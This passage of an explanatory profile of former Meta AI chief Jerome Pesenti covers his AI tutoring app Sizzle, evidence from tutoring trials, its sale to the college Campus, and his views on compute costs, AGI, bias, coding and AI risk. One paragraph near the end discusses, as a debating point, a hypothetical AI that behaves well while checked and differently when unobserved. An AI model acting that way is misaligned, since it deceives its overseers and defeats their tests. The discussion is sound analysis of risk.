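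The software started with many guesses about each student's initial level, speed of learning and likely ceiling. After each problem, a language model judged how many serious attempts the student had made, ignoring changes that only tidied the code, and whether the student had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer. A record of right and wrong answers would have been of little use, because beginners almost always fail on the first try, often because of a typing error. The software then gave more weight to the guesses that fitted the language model's judgments. To choose the next problem, it simulated many possible sequences of problems and set the first one from the sequence with the best predicted result.

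At the end, the students took a written exam without devices. The group with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained more, about 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. Both groups completed the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time and made more attempts. That extra effort statistically accounts for almost all of the gain, although the researchers caution that they didn't assign effort at random.

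This is good evidence for Pesenti's view that software can choose what a learner should practise next, and some evidence that it works by keeping people engaged. It is much weaker evidence that an app can win a teenager's attention from TikTok, because the Taipei students had required homework and could earn a government-endorsed certificate to use in college applications, whereas Sizzle had to persuade people to open the app. The results also cover only 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded dropouts, suspected cheats and some others.

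### Users and learning

Two months after its launch, Sizzle had more than 75,000 weekly users, and the number was growing by 20 percent a week. That growth couldn't last, since it would have led to nearly a billion weekly users within a year. By October 2025, more than 1.7 million people had used the app, according to Campus (2025), the online college that was buying Sizzle. The two figures don't show how much Sizzle grew in between, because the first counts users in a single week and the second counts everyone who had ever used the app, including people who tried it only once.

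Pesenti had told Fore and Suarez that the company would aim to measure "how much learning people do", not how much they used the app. When Sarlin asked what Sizzle had done for its users, Pesenti recommended reading the reviews, in which students said they got better grades in less time. The app averages 4.8 out of 5 from about 2,400 ratings. But students it didn't help are more likely to have deleted it than reviewed it, and those who did well can't know what grade they would have got without it.

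Even detailed usage data wouldn't settle the matter. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of another AI tutor, Medly, that randomly assigned pupils in English secondary schools to revise science for half an hour a week, either with Medly or with any other materials they liked. Among the Medly pupils, each extra question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. But diligent pupils answer more questions and would probably have done better anyway, so a company couldn't fairly advertise this as proof that its app works.

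Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the comparison group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. That is a large effect for about two hours of revision, but nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the comparison group. Sizzle would need a similar comparison to support its claim to improve grades, because user counts and reviews are no substitute.

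### The sale to Campus

Campus announced on 10 October 2025 that it had bought Sizzle AI and that Pesenti would become the college's chief technology officer. The college's lawyers, Morris, Manning & Martin, confirmed that he had taken up the post and said the price was undisclosed (*MMM Represents Campus in Acquisition of Sizzle AI*, 2025).

Campus is an accredited two-year college that teaches live classes online. Many of its teachers also work at universities such as Stanford and Howard. Students earn an associate degree and can then look for work or transfer to a four-year university. According to Particle.news' *Campus Hires Former Meta AI Chief Jerome Pesenti as CTO*, Campus charges $7,320 a year, has more than 3,000 students and accepts Pell Grants, the federal grants for students from poorer families. An undated article in Black Enterprise puts the number of active students at about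 2,000.

The college, Campus, had raised more than $100 million from investors including Founders Fund, General Catalyst, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Sarlin mentioned that Sizzle had been raising its own money, but Campus didn't disclose how much or from whom.

Campus planned to combine Sizzle's exercises with its live classes, so that after a lesson students could practise on material suited to what they already knew. Teachers would see where each student was struggling while the course was still running. Pesenti's team would lead the college's engineering. Tade Oyerinde, the founder of Campus, said that the purchase "accelerates our engineering roadmap by 2-3 years". This was the buyer's own estimate, made on the day of the announcement, and outsiders cannot check it.

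Pesenti had avoided selling to institutions, but after the sale he worked for one, with a tiny fraction of the app's users. In return he gained access to data that a consumer app rarely has, such as who passed the exam, who dropped out and who graduated. Campus has a few thousand students, enough to run a trial like the one in Taipei and find out whether the software helps. In the announcement, Pesenti repeated his old complaint that "Big Tech has spent years building AI to keep people scrolling".

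The app remains on the App Store under the college's name, *Campus*. It still offers to turn anyone's notes, documents or video links into exercises, with subscriptions at $9.99 and $69.99, presumably for a month and a year. Sizzle AI, Inc. is still the seller.

By July 2026 the college also offered a degree in healthcare administration, and that month it added six courses in applied AI to every degree. The announcement, Campus (2026), does not mention Pesenti or Sizzle. This omission is only weak evidence about his position, because the announcement was about what the college teaches, and the chief technology officer is responsible for the software.

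## What has he said about AGI, AI risk and the cost of progress, and how has it held up?

Pesenti made most of his public statements about the future of AI between 2019 and 2023. He thought progress was becoming too expensive to sustain, that human-level AI was far off, and that people who feared a machine takeover were worrying about the wrong thing. He badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training and how good AI would become at writing code, but he was right that the growth in computing had to slow. His complaint about the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

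### "Hit the wall"

In July 2019 Pesenti told a conference audience that the demand for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, was "keeping me up at night". VentureBeat (2019) reported that he cited an OpenAI analysis that found the compute behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. He said Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on a single experiment. He expected them to use more compute each year, but not ten times more, and wanted researchers to get more out of the machines they had. VentureBeat's example of a cheaper approach was Pluribus, a poker program unveiled the same day by FAIR and Carnegie Mellon, which could take on world-class players and cost $150 to train.

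He went further in a Wired interview that December, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, saying that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. An experiment might now cost seven figures, he said, but it would never cost nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". He said the field would "hit the wall" at some point, and in many ways already had.

Other outlets took this as a forecast about AI as a whole, under headlines such as Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* and Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019). Pesenti told Turck in 2020 that he had only been "stating the obvious" that tenfold growth couldn't last. He was still pushing his own team to build larger models, and said that the gains from scale had surprised many experts, himself included. He also said that Facebook spent more on running models than on training them,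 because each new post triggered hundreds of models.

The clarification is fair only to the first half of what he told Wired. He had also named a ceiling on costs, which his own growth rate would soon have exceeded. If a top experiment cost $5 million in 2019, tenfold annual growth would take it to $50 million in 2020, $500 million (nine figures) in 2021 and $5 billion (ten figures) in 2022. So either the growth was about to slow sharply or the ceiling was wrong.

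Both turned out to be true. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In mid-2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. If costs rose from $5 million to $1 billion in five years, they grew just under threefold a year. Tenfold annual growth would have brought them to $500 billion by 2024.

Pesenti had also blurred the difference between compute and cost. According to Mic, OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about elevenfold a year. Spending rises more slowly than compute because chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. Compute growth has also slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Pesenti was right about the slowdown, which was the more important of his two technical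 points.

He misjudged what companies would be willing to pay. Facebook made more than $18 billion in profit in 2019, so it could already have afforded a nine-figure experiment, but it had no reason to run one while large models were research projects that brought in no money of their own. Once companies could sell access to the models, or raise money on the promise of doing so, they could treat the same expense as an investment.

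People still argue about whether that investment will pay off. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of Pesenti's old employer IBM, puts the cost of filling a one-gigawatt AI data centre with chips at about $80 billion, according to eeNews Europe. The industry has announced plans for roughly 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion. Krishna estimates that the industry would need about $800 billion in profit a year just to service that capital, and he doesn't believe it will earn that much. Pesenti made the same argument on a much smaller scale. He was wrong about individual experiments, but his argument could still prove right about total spending.

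### The quarrel over "AGI"

Pesenti criticized the term AGI before his public row about it. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn in January 2020. He thought it was wrong to treat human intelligence as a single, general-purpose system, and he disliked the term's association with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people. He preferred narrower goals, such as software that could carry a skill from one task to another or learn from less data. He was objecting to the name more than to the ambition, since LeCun had founded FAIR with the explicit aim of creating human-like intelligence.

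The row began in May 2020, when CNBC quoted unnamed AI researchers who considered Elon Musk's warnings about AI sensational and ill-informed. Pesenti publicly agreed, writing on Twitter that Musk had "no idea what he is talking about" when it came to AI, that AGI did not exist, and that nobody was close to matching human intelligence. In a second tweet, reproduced by The Next Web, he agreed that AI carried many risks but said that Musk talked about "the wrong ones (machines taking over)" and so distracted people from real issues such as fairness.

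Musk replied only "Facebook sucks", Rogers reported for Fox News. Smith (2020) reports in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* that Pesenti said he was giving his personal opinion but that colleagues, including LeCun, agreed with him. LeCun retorted that engineers at Tesla, Musk's car company, depended on Facebook's PyTorch.

Pesenti gave Turck a fuller explanation, arguing that human intelligence isn't general but heavily adapted to human survival on this planet. He also complained that people use "AGI" to mean three different things, namely a machine as intelligent as a person, one that could solve every problem, and one that would keep improving itself. Achieving the first wouldn't guarantee either of the others.

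Pesenti's first argument is weaker. Most people who use the term "AGI" mean AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which doesn't require human intelligence to be general in any deeper sense. Pesenti treated "human-level intelligence" as something a machine might one day reach, and many people would call that AGI. His second argument is better, because showing that AI will soon match people at office work doesn't show that it will improve itself without limit.

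Researchers have since tried to define the term more precisely. Fortune (2026) described a framework from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that included Yoshua Bengio. The framework divides general intelligence into ten areas taken from a well-tested psychological model of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. This definition answers Pesenti's charge that the term is meaningless, since researchers can test a model against it, but it also fits his view that human intelligence is a bundle of particular abilities. Google DeepMind has proposed another scheme, so the field still has no agreed measure. Better models can't settle this dispute, because people could still disagree about whether to call a machine "general" even if it outdid every mathematician.

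### Bias and GPT-3

In July 2020, two months after the exchange with Musk, Pesenti tried an app that used GPT-3, OpenAI's new large language model, to write a tweet from a single word. He entered "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" and posted the offensive results. In his tweet, which AIhub reproduced, he wrote that GPT-3 is "surprising and creative but it's also unsafe due to harmful biases". He wanted more work on responsible AI before anyone put such models into products. The AI Incident Database later listed the episode as Incident 222.

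OpenAI's own researchers had described the problem in a paper. They reported that GPT-3 described women more often by their appearance and associated Black people with consistently low sentiment, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020). Altman replied that he shared Pesenti's concerns. He said that OpenAI had limited the release partly to review safety first, and that a new filter for toxic language was on by default.

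Facebook's own models had the same weakness. The company had trained its BlenderBot chatbot partly on Reddit, and Pesenti told Turck that he wouldn't advise training a production bot that way. In August 2022, less than two months after he left, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public. Fortune (2022) reported that the bot soon repeated anti-Semitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meta had warned that it could be unsafe. Its failure supports Pesenti's technical point, but also suggests that the problem in the GPT-3 episode wasn't unique to OpenAI.

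He was less convincing about where bias comes from. In 2019 he said that it typically came from the data, not from the people who built the system. A case in VentureBeat's report of the same event complicates this. The camera in Facebook's Portal video-calling device didn't work properly on people with darker skin, and Lade Obamehinti, a business lead at the company, found the fault because it didn't work on her. Even if the data caused the fault, finding it depended on who worked at the company. An outside analysis counted 146 people at FAIR at the time, none of them of African descent. Pesenti did say that the field was "very far from where we ought to be" on diversity.

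By late 2022 he had widened the criticism to image generators. He told Weights & Biases that typing "CEO" or "assistant" gave you an extreme stereotype every time, and that using such a model in production would be terrible. The other great weakness, he said, was control, since nobody could guarantee what a model would produce.

Within a year he was using GPT-4 in a product for teenagers. He told IoT For All's *How AI is Transforming Education* (2023) that Sizzle's answers were fully accurate about 75 percent of the time, and that the steps were right in about 90 percent of cases, even if the final answer might not be. He wanted to improve on this but considered it good enough to be useful. He had moved from asking for guarantees to asking whether a flawed tool did more good than harm. This wasn't simply a contradiction, since a homework app can tolerate more errors than many other products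 and GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.

### Code and developers' jobs

His views on programming changed even faster. In the Weights & Biases interview, Lukas Biewald said he could hardly believe how well AI wrote code, and asked whether such tools were starting to help build the next generation of AI. Pesenti called this "super overstated" and compared the tools to autocomplete in email. He argued that code that is 99 percent accurate may be worse than none, because finding the one bug can take longer than writing the program from scratch. He granted that the tools would make programmers faster, but added that "you can write worse code faster". He said there was "no way" developers would lose their jobs.

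In October 2023 he told Fore and Suarez that he hired only developers who could use tools like GPT and Copilot, a coding assistant. Two months later he told IoT For All that such tools made programmers 30 to 50 percent more effective. He gave no measurements, though he employed programmers himself.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which is far beyond auto-complete. Another of his predictions is also out of date. In 2020 he told Turck that only people with a programming background would be able to build with AI any time soon, and recalled decades of false promises that business people would write their own software. Today anyone can describe a simple program in plain English and get a working version.

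Pesenti's worry about guarantees has held up better. He said that a system that could guarantee correct code would be "a complete revolution". Something close to that now exists in mathematics, where a researcher can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of this kind, which showed that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined. Outside experts accepted the proof the following month, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Most commercial software has no such check. Programmers rely on tests, which can miss the bugs Pesenti worried about, and often nobody has written down exactly what the program should do.

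On jobs, the evidence so far is more favorable to Pesenti. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The study covers many occupations besides programming, and such a gap can open without dismissals if firms hire fewer beginners. His flat denial therefore still holds for established developers but looks doubtful for people trying to become developers. One possible reason, suggested by his own hiring rule, is that a company whose programmers each do 50 percent more work may need fewer new ones.

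### How far away is human-level AI?

The published transcript of Pesenti's conversation with Turck doesn't establish when he expected AI to match human intelligence, although he clearly ruled out the 2020s. He says first that it won't happen in the next decade, then that it will happen in the next two or three decades, and then that it will take much longer. He may have said "not" in the second statement too, or the transcriber may have left something out.

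By late 2022 he placed himself "squarely in the middle" between enthusiasts for AGI and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning. Marcus had argued in Nautilus that deep-learning systems fail on cases unlike their training data, as when a self-driving Tesla didn't recognise a person holding up a stop sign. Pesenti thought Marcus took his criticism too far. He said he was "blown away" by the latest models and wouldn't have predicted them a year earlier. But he also said the field was "1% done" on the way to human intelligence, because each advance showed how much more there was to intelligence than people had thought.

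He had given Turck the same figure two and a half years earlier. If the latest advances had astonished him and the figure still hadn't changed, he was using it to mean "a very long way", not as an estimate. It also can't be compared with GPT-5's 57 percent, because he never said what he was counting.

Mathematical results in 2026 make Pesenti's "a very long way" hard to defend for at least one demanding kind of thought. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis posted on LessWrong under the name djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. Pesenti predicted where AI would succeed much better than how far it would advance. In 2020 he named AI for science as one of two fields in which he would start a company, expected it to break through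 "in the coming years", and mentioned that his team had already applied the transformer to proteins and to calculus.

Proving theorems is only one part of human intelligence, and forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match the rest. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, a possibility that Biewald raised and Pesenti dismissed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. Assuming that AI will outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record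 of prediction, by 2047.

These groups were judging different milestones, and the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. Other prominent researchers shared Pesenti's skepticism at the start of 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said that large language models would never get there, according to Fortune (2026). Pesenti's claim about the 2020s could still come true, but it looks less certain now than when he made it.

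### Present harms and future ones

Pesenti told Turck that developers needed to make AI systems less biased, more robust, more transparent and easier to control, and that they could start without imagining a computer taking over the world. A car company, for example, must make sure its software won't suddenly steer a car off the road, whatever happens in thirty years. He added that solving these problems would also help protect people from any later dangers.

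He held to this view after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. LeCun, the third, had not signed when the statement came out, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). That December Pesenti told IoT For All that he wasn't worried about "doomer risks" such as an AI takeover, but did worry about existing systems, which could fill the web with worthless text. In Silicon Republic's *Former Meta VP says AI has ‘thrown a wrench’ in education* (2024), he called for new laws on privacy and the ethical use of AI that would protect vulnerable people without stifling innovation. His known remarks since then are about education. He last addressed an AI takeover almost three years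 ago and may have changed his mind.

There is a good case for his claim that work on present harms protects against later ones. Engineers can test a remedy for a fault they see every day, but they can only guess at how to fix a machine that doesn't exist. Some of the skills are also the same. A company that can't stop its chatbot from insulting people has little reason to trust its control over a far more capable system. Altman's answer to the GPT-3 complaint is a small example. OpenAI was holding back a model for a safety review because of ordinary harms like toxic language, and a developer would need the same habit before releasing a dangerous model.

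The case against Pesenti's view is that the harms he lists are mostly visible. A person can read an offensive tweet and train the model not to repeat it. People who fear a takeover have in mind a system that behaves well while anyone is checking and differently once it has the chance, and such a system would pass those tests. Facebook's proactive rate had a milder version of the same problem, since it left out harmful posts that nobody detected. Developers also fix ordinary faults by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

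So how much work on present harms helps prevent a takeover depends on the harm. Better ways to control a model or understand why it acts as it does would help with both, while a camera that works on every skin colour is worth having for its own sake but does almost nothing to prevent a takeover. The overlap also weakens Pesenti's complaint about Musk. If research on control protects people now and later, fear of a takeover is another reason to fund it and needn't distract anyone from the problems Pesenti cared about.
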